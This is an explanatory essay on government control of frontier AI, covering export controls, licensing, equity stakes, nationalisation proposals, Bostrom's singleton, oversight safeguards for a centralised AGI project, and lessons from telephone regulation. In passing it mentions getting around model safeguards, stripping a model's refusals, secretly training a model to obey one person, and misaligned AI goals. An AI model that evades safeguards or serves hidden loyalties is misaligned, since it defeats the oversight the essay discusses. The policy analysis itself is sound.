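# State Control of Advanced AI, Regional AGI Systems and the Prospect of a Single Global Agent

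## What would state control of advanced AI mean, and what is a "single global agent"?

State control of advanced AI is a government's power to decide how companies build, release and use the most capable AI models. It ranges from requiring developers to report test results to public ownership of the developers themselves. These models, known as frontier AI, come from a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent, so their governments could affect almost every user in the world.

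Many developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive work, though definitions vary. If they succeed, the world might have one such system or several, each under a different government. People discussing a single system often use the phrase "single global agent", which has at least three meanings.

### How a frontier model is made and served

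A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

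Training an AI model produces a file of parameters, which are essentially the model's weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

Running a trained model is called inference. A user's request travels to a data centre, where chips use the model's weights to compute an answer and send it back. Developers usually combine the model with other software, such as content filters and web access, to make a finished system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built from several models, including GPT-5. An AI agent is a system that also has tools, such as a browser and a memory, and can plan and carry out a task over many steps.

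Developers release models in two ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers the company controls, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, the developer publishes the weights. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that have already been published.

### Where a state can take hold

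There are six main places along this chain where a government can intervene: chips, power, cloud, weights, release and use.

Chips are comparatively easy to control because they are physical goods made by few firms. In October 2022 the United States tightened its export controls (rules that require a government licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or persons) on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Electricity is a slower means of control. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, and the infrastructure takes years to build, so a government that controls planning permission and grid connections can speed up or stall a data centre. Many developers also train or serve their models on computers rented from cloud companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI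 Labs?* suggests that these companies may become "quasi-regulators", citing reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model.

Weights are harder to control because they can cross a border as data. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Customers who can only query a closed model can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher".

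At release, a state can demand tests or refuse permission. Once the model is in use, the state can limit who gets an account and for what purpose, or require the provider to watch for misuse. These limits are also imperfect, since restrictions based on nationality are hard to enforce account by account. With an open-weight model, the state has largely lost control over the weights and release. It can still restrict chips and cloud services and punish harmful uses, but it can no longer rely on the developer to monitor users.

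### A ladder of control

Governments' powers over companies can be ranked from weakest to strongest. The examples of the weaker powers come from AI, and those of the stronger powers come from chips and steel.

1. Disclosure: the developer tells the state what it is building. A 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters with the US government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, and notes that it did not last.
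2. Testing before release: officials examine the model before the public gets it. A US order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day route for this.
3. Licensing: the developer needs permission to supply the model. In the same month the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person.
4. Directed access: the state picks the customers. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised of the two models.
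5. Equity stake: the state buys part of the company. The US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the company.
6. Operational control: the state runs a business that someone else owns. Britain did this with British Steel in 2025, after its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was considering closing the blast furnaces. UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026), a ministerial statement from February of that year, describes officials on site in Scunthorpe, supporting uninterrupted production and monitoring the use of public money.
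7. Ownership: the state takes the company itself, which is nationalisation in the ordinary sense. British Steel passed into public ownership in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that an independent evaluation would decide whether Jingye receives any compensation.

For frontier developers, public discussion has reached the fifth rung. President Trump warmed to partial government ownership in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, as Kalash (2026) notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

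### Owning, deciding and having first call

A higher rung does not always give the state more power. Intel's announcement describes the government's holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The Commerce Department owned no part of Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. Owning a company, deciding what it may release, and having priority access to its product are separate powers, though people often conflate them.

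First call is the right to be served before other customers. It matters in AI because inference takes up chips, so a data centre busy with government work has less capacity for everyone else. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make firms fill defence orders before other orders. The Cairo Review predicts that officials will consider measures of that type if a leading developer refuses to allow certain uses. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute of this sort over the terms of use for Claude models that Anthropic already supplied for classified work. Anthropic ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected.

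The table shows how the three powers fall at each rung.

| Rung | Who owns the developer | Who decides on release | Who has first call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Private owners | Developer | Developer chooses |
| Voluntary testing | Private owners | Developer | Developer chooses, but the state sees the model early |
| Licensing | Private owners | State has a veto | Developer chooses among permitted customers |
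| Directed access | Private owners | State, customer by customer | Customers the state approves |
| Passive equity stake | State, in part | Developer | Developer chooses |
| Operational control | Private owners | State | State, if it wants |
| Ownership | State | State, unless it delegates | State, if it wants |

Kalash argues that nationalisation begins with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and security vetoes, and that by this definition the nationalisation of AI is already under way. This very wide definition covers both a passive shareholding, which may change no decisions, and a veto, which can stop a product overnight. Kalash's own proposal depends on keeping the two apart, with the state holding its shares through a separate public fund that has capped or suspended voting rights and no power over what models produce.

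"Soft nationalisation" is a more useful term for intermediate levels of state control, where a government has authority over a private company's key decisions but does not own the company. It might add powers one at a time as its security worries grow, and together they may come close to full control even though no single step looks like a takeover. The Cairo Review forecasts that the United States will start with reporting and evaluation, then set conditions on training and release, and then move to classified development and government priority over computing capacity. Outright nationalisation remains an option for a crisis.

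The article counts the 2023 reporting order as an early step in soft nationalisation, which seems too broad a use of the term. Restaurants are inspected too, and nobody calls them softly nationalised. On the definition above, the term starts to apply at licensing, where the company can no longer act without the state's agreement.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development together in one project under its direct control. This would not require literally nationalising the companies, though the practical result could be similar. Whether rival developers still exist is therefore a better test than ownership for distinguishing a single project from soft nationalisation. Under soft nationalisation, several companies continue to compete, raise money and choose much of their own research, while the state holds a veto at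 certain points. In a single project, one organisation does the work and the government sets its aims.

Two further terms come from older industries. A common carrier is a business legally required to serve every customer on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as telephone companies have been. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, such as local electricity wires. Neither idea requires public ownership. Common carriage is in tension with directed access, which lets the state choose a company's customers.

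### Three meanings of "single global agent"

The first meaning is a global service, one provider's system offered worldwide. Many people may use it for unrelated purposes, and it is "single" only in that one company runs it. A rule in one country can change such a service for the whole world. The licence order of June 2026 concerned foreign persons, but Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the affected models for everybody. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

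The second is a cross-border agent, which acts for one user in several jurisdictions. For example, a manufacturer might ask an agent to collect staff records in Munich, compare them with payroll data in Chicago and file a report with an office in Shanghai. If German law bars the records from leaving the country, the agent cannot finish the job as instructed, even if every step is lawful in the other two places. The provider of a global service can withdraw from one country and continue elsewhere, but an agent in the middle of a task often cannot, because the task spans the border.

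The third meaning is much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory (Bostrom, 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans, but a singleton does not have to involve AI or be a government. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could also fill the role, and even a moral code might qualify if it spread everywhere, enforced itself and coordinated behaviour across the whole of society.

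A singleton does not have to be uniform. Bostrom allows for one that contains many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and for one that deliberately preserves regional diversity. For example, a world federation that lets Europe ban facial recognition while Asia permits it is still a singleton if it could overrule either region. If Europe could keep its ban against the federation's will, there would be no singleton. Regional law under a singleton therefore exists only because the singleton allows it, whereas for a global service or a cross-border agent it is an outside constraint.

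Evidence about one of these meanings does not carry over to another. A chatbot with a billion users in 150 countries would be a global service, but its owner would still have no power to tax anyone or redraw a border. Similarly, Bostrom's 2005 forecast that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually is not evidence about whether one company will dominate the AI market.

The alternative to a single system is a set of regional AGI systems, each of which a developer builds or operates under the law of one state or bloc, mainly to serve that territory. The term overlaps with "sovereign AI", which means that a state can control the AI's computing power, weights, data or operation without another state's permission. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a growing number of countries that want control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders.

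A system can be regional without being fully sovereign. The European Union plans four or five large computing sites of about 100,000 processors each, run by European-led consortia, but the processors will be imported. An AGI system trained there could be subject to European law and serve mainly Europeans, yet still depend on foreign governments for new chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore assess sovereignty layer by layer, asking which capabilities a state controls and at what cost.

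Regional systems could coexist with some kinds of single global agent. A cross-border agent could use a European system for one step of a task and an American system for the next. Regional systems could also exist inside a singleton, if one higher authority controlled them all. But they would displace a global service that everyone uses on the same terms.

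## Why might a government take over frontier AI, and why might it hold back?

The people who want the US government to take over frontier AI include defence hawks, socialists and a computer-security expert, and they want it for different reasons. Some of their aims don't require a takeover. Strict security rules might keep model weights out of foreign hands, and a tax could give the public a share of the profits. The objections depend on the form of control. A forced merger of rival labs might drive researchers away, but a passive government shareholding probably would not.

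### Military and cyber power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the security argument its best-known form in June 2024. "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), forecast that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". The argument behind the forecast runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI will arrive within about a decade.
2. It will decide which countries are secure, much as nuclear weapons did.
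3. Start-up companies are unfit to hold such a weapon, and only the government's chain of command has a record of doing so.
4. So the government should take charge of building AGI.

Aschenbrenner supported the third premise by pointing to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days, after about 700 employees threatened to resign. In the proposed project, the leading labs would merge, voluntarily or under compulsion. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the core researchers would move into a secure facility for classified work.

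*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Many of the technical forecasts held up, including the one that models would improve by spending more computation on each answer, but most of the political ones did not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars forecast, and export controls had loosened. The government had instead become a customer, and Claude was the first AI model authorised for classified networks. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast of a government takeover could still come true. The licence order of June 2026, issued after Dubach's cut-off, was a step in that direction, but it left Anthropic privately owned and competing with the other labs.

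Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a state can direct the use of a weapon without running the factory, as the United States does with fighter aircraft built by private contractors. A takeover could also destroy the lead that the government wanted to control, argues jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026). An older, reliable model is good enough for many military purposes, but small advantages compound in cyberwarfare, so the government needs frontier models. Staying at the frontier depends on a few researchers' unwritten knowledge of what works. Many of them are already rich, and in California they can move to a rival at will.

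The essay describes a hypothetical, escalating dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon compels the company to supply its current model, which falls behind within three months. It then demands a version of the newest model without its refusals, which are built into the weights. Anthropic loses the legal fight and complies, but the work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave. Investors realise that the state can requisition what they paid for, so the company struggles to raise money while it still owes billions of dollars for computing. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats, and security clearances divide the staff. By the end, the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

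This scenario is invented, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how likely it is. Meta's experience supports it to some extent. The company hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still hadn't caught up by early 2026, which suggests that a working team is hard to reassemble elsewhere. But jhallard also says that labs are automating their own research, which weakens the objection. A government could wait until a company depends on 15 executives rather than 200 irreplaceable researchers, when it would be much easier to control.

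### Theft of the weights

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). That period ended in June 2026. In early 2026, Jhallard put the American lead at about seven months, but a short lead does not prove theft. Dubach notes, in discussing the Chinese company DeepSeek, that methods also spread through published papers and reverse engineering.

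The argument from theft does not depend on that forecast. An owner cannot recall weights once they are stolen or published. On their own, private companies probably cannot stop a determined state from stealing weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that preventing such theft may be impossible without government assistance. If one government project could guard the weights better than several companies could, that would be a reason to merge the companies' projects.

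The RAND finding supports government assistance, but the state could assist several companies at once. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether merging them would improve security further. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more buildings and staff to protect. Forethought concludes that the weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would put more effort into stealing them. A merger is therefore more likely to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive.

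Comparisons with the Manhattan Project can mislead. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because bombs need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are scarce physical materials. Dubach argues that AI has no equivalent material once a model's weights have leaked. A thief would still need chips to run the model, however.

### Racing between companies

Companies that compete to release the strongest model have a reason to cut any safety work that delays them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project would have no domestic rival, so it could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. The government should merge the labs if racing is dangerous enough and no milder measure would stop it.

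Forethought suspects that something milder than a government takeover could work. Regulation could hold every company to the same standard. Merging companies into one project might not end racing either, since teams inside it could still race one another. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. But Forethought admits that good regulation of catastrophic risk is hard and may not arrive in time.

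Another argument for a single project applies even if no one is rushing. If some AGI designs are dangerous in ways that testing misses, every extra project is another chance to build one, even if each team is careful. People who hold this view may also see a government project's bureaucracy as an advantage, since it would slow the work.

The effect on China could outweigh any of these gains. Forethought argues that the pressure to race depends on the size of the lead, because a country that is far ahead can pause without losing its lead when AI is passing human level and safety work is most valuable. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead. But China might respond by merging its own labs, stealing more aggressively, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be harder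 to pause. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race, though that might be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond.

The military argument also depends on how long a lead lasts. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the claim that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead, and finds that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri is writing about deregulation, but the figure counts equally against a state project to reach AGI first, since winning may bring only a few months' advantage. However, if AI systems help to build better ones, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

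### Accountability to the public

The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a democratic argument for seizure in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Ackerman argues that AI threatens people's jobs, freedom and possibly lives, and that a handful of private owners decide how much of that risk everyone else must bear. He sees this as a struggle over sovereignty that the public must win. The follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), argues that the owners should get nothing for their companies.

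Ackerman's evidence includes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm. That seems too harsh, since limiting one legal power does not make smaller harms lawful. But it is reasonable to object to a company drafting the rules for its own products.

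Ackerman set out a legal route to a takeover a year earlier in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (2025), published in the newsletter Forever Wars. When AI companies run short of money and ask for help, the president could use the Defense Production Act to impose contracts at nearly confiscatory prices, and the companies could enter receivership, where an appointed manager runs them. The plan faces serious obstacles. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and in 1953 Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hopes courts will defer to claims of national security, suggests adding judges if they do not, and accepts that the plan has little political support now.

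The main problem with this argument is that one person would hold the powers. Taking AI away from a few executives and giving it to the president makes control more democratic only if Congress, courts and voters can restrain the president. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued against nationalisation in June 2026, noting that the Trump administration had used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If officials had similar influence over AI companies, Thierer argues, they could press for changes in what models tell people. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, also warns that a public stake would give officials a way to police content quietly.

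These examples support a narrower conclusion than the one Thierer draws, since some stakes, such as the one in Intel, are passive. Thierer also complains that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage. The government owns none of those broadcasters, but officials who can withhold a licence can still apply pressure. Anyone who fears political control of AI should therefore worry about licensing as well as ownership.

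Forethought takes the concern about power further and gives it as the main reason a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. A project without competitors would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained a model to obey a particular person. The project would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. All of this would make it easier for a small group to seize and keep power.

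Private ownership poses a milder form of the same danger, since a few companies already train the leading models. How much danger a merger would add therefore depends on how concentrated the industry would otherwise become.

### A public share of the profits

If AI replaces a large share of workers, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, which trained their models partly on material the public wrote. On this view, the public has a claim to part of the proceeds and could collect it by owning shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take the shares through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the equity of the major AI companies. President Trump described his version as a "partnership" that "would be a beautiful thing", Lichtenberg reported while officials were exploring possible stakes.

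*Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, in the *Washington Examiner*, calls the tax a euphemism for confiscation. Whether the transfer is fair to the owners is partly a question of values, but even a fair transfer would create a practical problem. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it fined the company, delayed a model or helped a competitor. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom Thierer quotes, observed in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that set American air fares and routes, and decided that the only remedy was to abolish it. A government that owned part of an AI company would have a stronger reason to protect it than those regulators had to protect airlines they did not own.

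Thierer would instead rely on broad taxes, which would raise revenue without giving the state an interest in any particular company's success. Unlike a tax on profits, however, shares capture value before any profits appear, which could matter for companies with enormous valuations and heavy losses. A fund without voting rights would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the government would still want the share price to rise. The argument therefore supports a public claim on AI income, but gives little reason for the state to decide how companies build or release their models.

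### Rescuing companies that investors abandon

Most proposals for nationalisation assume that AI companies will become immensely valuable. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue instead that the two companies may never make a lasting profit. The companies' models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. The best models are much alike, which holds prices down, and Chinese and open competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. Yet many people find the products useful and would miss them, so Schneier and Sanders argue that the government should take over the companies if investors give up on them.

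The new public body would have two parts. One would do research and product development like the national laboratories, with oversight from Congress. The other would run the computers like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated rates. Employees would earn civil-service pay, and neither executives nor investors would get a generous payout on leaving. Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI labs.

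The proposal's premises are in tension. If free models are nearly as good as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, the public would lose little if the two companies failed, and another company might buy their computers and hire their staff. The proposal makes more sense if the free models partly depend on the leading ones, for example through distillation, because then the whole field might slow down once nobody paid for work at the frontier.

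The pay rule is also risky. According to jhallard, a researcher in the top one per cent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile, so many of the best would leave if a private competitor survived. If the whole industry collapsed, they would have fewer alternatives. A takeover would also cost less, because the shares would be worth little, and this would ease the dispute over compensation. In the 1980s France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalised, the precedent Ackerman wants to avoid.

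A government can take over AI companies cheaply only if it is willing to let them fail first. The AI Now Institute, in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, argues that the US government has already begun bailing them out through direct investments, tax credits for data centres and help with sales abroad. If officials keep adding guarantees one at a time, the public could bear the losses without gaining control of the companies.

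Schneier earlier favoured a less drastic option, in which the government builds its own models while private companies continue to operate. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, he wrote that state control of private enterprise "remains anathema in American political culture". That judgement looks less secure now, because by mid-2026 a Republican president and a socialist senator had both supported partial state ownership.

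### Would control end in one national project?

Several obstacles make it hard to merge today's frontier labs into a single project. Some labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which have built their products and long-term plans around the labs' models. Separating the labs from these companies would lead to years of litigation and damage the stock market. Many American officials also believe that private competition produced the country's lead. Above all, soft nationalisation could give the government most of what it wants more easily, so full consolidation is more likely to happen in an emergency than gradually.

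Some people argue that consolidation will happen anyway, because training costs keep rising and only one project will be able to afford them. Forethought replies that rising costs imply fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. A leader that pulled far ahead through automated research might end the competition, but the government could require it to offer cheap access to its models. The government could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. Altman, who has an obvious interest in the matter as OpenAI's chief executive, has said of nationalisation that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

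Several governments could also run a joint project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how desirable this would be and what form it might take, but the group describes the series as unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single American project safer if it happens, without taking a position on whether it is wise. The proposal has seven parts: channels for reporting danger, rules for pausing, an oversight board, independent audit and risk monitoring, a unit for geopolitical crises, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on automated research.

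Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs. Any member of a technical team could halt a training run. To extend the halt, the employee would have to justify it to the auditors and risk monitors, in one example within an hour. More senior people would have to approve each further extension. The president could also order a halt. A worker whose objection met resistance could take it to a panel of experts, anonymously if necessary, under a procedure borrowed from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

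The AGI board would have the most power. Congress would authorize it to stop the project before pre-training, after pre-training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gains access to new systems or data. At each point, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The members would be civilians with technical expertise. One model for their appointment is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. Its members need Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board would make binding decisions.

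Automation makes this kind of oversight harder. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if automated researchers made the project 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing to keep up. The proposal therefore includes a fixed limit on how much AI may speed up the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal's scope, apart from a plan for responding to an attempted coup by people inside the project. Forethought suggests some ways to address it, such as having the project do only pre-training and safety testing while many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The table compares both sets of proposals with the main objections.

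| Objection | Proposed safeguard | How well it answers the objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state would judge the safety of its own product | Board with a legal veto; separate auditors and risk monitors | Fairly well, if the board will refuse the president who appointed it |
| One executive would hold too much power | Coup plan; private companies selling access; bans on lobbying and media investment | Weakly, because a government could later remove the limits |
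| Rivals would speed up or attack | Independent intelligence on rivals; crisis plans; technology to verify a pause | Partly, since rivals would still have to believe the assurances |
| Staff would leave and work would slow | Protected dissent, which might keep some safety researchers | Hardly at all, since the pauses would slow work further |

These rules are meant to slow the project down. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than people, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to stop before building such a system. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this, but a government that created the project to beat China might not.

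### When each case is strongest

The case for a single state project is strongest if automated research turns a short lead into a lasting one, and if companies cannot protect their model weights even with government help. It also depends on China being unable to respond in kind, perhaps because it lacks chips. The probability of losing control of AI matters too. The Forethought paper puts the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer projects and a credible way to pause. The case for taking over failing companies does not depend on any of these conditions. It is strongest after a crash, when shares are cheap and staff have few other offers.

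The case for holding back is strongest if rivals can match each advance within months, the state can secure several labs at once, and courts and Congress cannot reliably restrain the president. The last condition matters because the safeguards for a merged project all depend on institutions that the president might pressure or ignore. Under those conditions, licensing, security rules and taxes could achieve most of the legitimate aims of a takeover while leaving several independent developers in place.

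As automation reduces the number of researchers labs need, a government can take over a lab with less risk of it falling behind the frontier. But researchers can also check whoever controls the lab by refusing to work or resigning, so a government that no longer needed their cooperation could more easily abuse its control.

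## What does the regulation of telephone networks teach about AI?

The United States has tried most forms of control on its telephone system, including a year in which the Post Office ran it. Most European states owned theirs. People who want AI companies to serve all customers alike usually cite the American record. The international record is also relevant, because separate national monopolies provided one worldwide service, and regional AI systems might or might not be able to do the same.

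### Equal treatment for customers

The duty to treat customers alike is much older than the telephone. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that English courts applied it to inns from at least the fourteenth century. The *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), which the Vanderbilt University technology-policy researcher gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July, traces its history in telecommunications. Samuel Morse's telegraph company adopted the rule "the first to come shall be first served" in 1846, partly to stop speculators from profiting by getting news early. The company could still give government messages priority in "great public emergencies". New York put the principle into state law in 1848, and Connecticut extended its telegraph law in 1879 by inserting the words "or telephone".

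These laws protected people sending messages but did little for companies that wanted to connect to a rival's network. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent telephone companies started up. The Bell System, owned by AT&T, generally refused to link them to its long-distance lines. In towns with two telephone companies, some businesses had to rent a telephone from each. AT&T also bought many of its rivals and took control of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company.

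The Justice Department threatened to use antitrust law against this expansion. In December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general with an offer that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without the government's approval. The offer did not require Bell to connect local calls with a competitor in the same town, so it did little for local competition. AT&T kept its dominance by accepting limits on its conduct.

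### The takeover of 1918

In July 1918 Congress authorised President Wilson to take control of the telegraph and telephone systems for the rest of the war. Supporters cited military security and a threatened strike by telegraph operators. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had also long wanted the Post Office to own the wires. The government took possession on 1 August, but it left Bell's managers in charge and paid the company for the use of its network.

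Burleson introduced a charge for connecting new telephones in September 1918 and raised long-distance rates in January 1919, as wages and other costs rose. State regulators argued that he had no right to override the local rates they had set, but the Supreme Court ruled for the federal government in June 1919. A strike by operators in New England stopped most of the region's telephone service for several days in April 1919.

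By then the war had ended, which removed the main reason for federal control. The higher charges were unpopular, and a new Congress ordered the government to return the networks at the end of July 1919. Taxpayers covered the operating deficit, and AT&T got its network back intact, with higher rates.

The episode is weak evidence about whether governments can run complicated technology, because the same people ran the telephone network before, during and after the takeover. But it shows that a temporary takeover can be reversed when the main asset is copper wire, which holds its value for decades. An AI company would be harder to hand back, because its models quickly become outdated and its researchers can leave.

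### Opening the Bell System

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and gave it authority over interstate telephone service. Companies had to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable rates, without unreasonable discrimination between customers. In 1942 Congress gave the president the power, still in force today, to take control of wire networks during a war or the threat of one, with compensation for the owners.

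AT&T could meet these duties to callers and still shut out other companies. Before the break-up it had more than 85 per cent of local service, 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of the equipment market, according to *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, an essay by Lawrence, the policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Local lines were the hardest part of the business for a newcomer to copy. AT&T used its control of them to protect its long-distance and equipment businesses, for example by forbidding customers to attach other companies' equipment.

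The FCC struck down that ban in 1968, in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked a two-way radio to a telephone call. AT&T had argued that outside equipment could damage the network. The commission decided that customers could attach any device that did no harm, and a standard telephone jack later made this easy. Lawrence reports that the number of equipment companies nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and the change allowed customers to connect answering machines, fax machines and computer modems.

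An antitrust settlement in 1982 went further, and AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which separated from it in 1984. AT&T kept its equipment maker, Western Electric, but the local companies no longer had an owner that wanted them to buy Western Electric's equipment. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research centre, but its output of high-quality patents did not fall. Patenting across the industry rose and became more varied, though cheaper electronics probably explain some of the rise.

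Congress tried to bring competition to local telephone lines with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act let local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets and required established telephone companies to open their networks to newcomers. The FCC took more than 100 regulatory actions to implement it. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) finds the results disappointing, concluding that "scale won" and that mergers have since reassembled much of the old AT&T. Lawrence is more positive, noting that three large mobile networks and several smaller ones now compete where Bell once had almost everything. He attributes their regular upgrades to competition between separate networks rather than to rules that made companies share one.

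Both accounts are compatible with the fairly modest lesson for AI that high fixed costs don't have to lead to a single supplier, though a few large firms are likely to remain. Regulators had their clearest success at the telephone jack, where anyone could check whether a device worked and whether the phone company had let the customer plug it in.

### How national monopolies made one telephone service

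In most of Europe a single state body ran the post, the telegraph and the telephone. Britain's Post Office took over the main private telephone company in 1912. These administrations could extend lines to unprofitable villages, but they competed with other public services for investment, and in the 1960s and 1970s many households waited months or years for a telephone. They also controlled what equipment customers could attach to the network. The European Commission ordered member states to open the equipment market in 1988, twenty years after Carterfone, and most of the European Union opened voice service to competition in 1998. By then several governments had turned their telephone administrations into companies and begun selling shares in them.

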